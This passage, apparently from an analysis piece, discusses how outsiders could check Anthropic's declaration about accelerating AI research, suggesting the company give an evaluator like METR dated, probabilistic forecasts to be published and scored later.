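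Outsiders have little to check such a declaration against. METR lists Anthropic's forecasts for future models among the material it could not publish, and the filing doesn't specify which models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Anthropic could confidentially give an evaluator forecasts with probabilities and dates, which the evaluator would publish and score later. One forecast might be a 70% chance that the pace will be at least double by the following November. The score would be hard to interpret, though, if the declaration led Anthropic to slow its research in the meantime.
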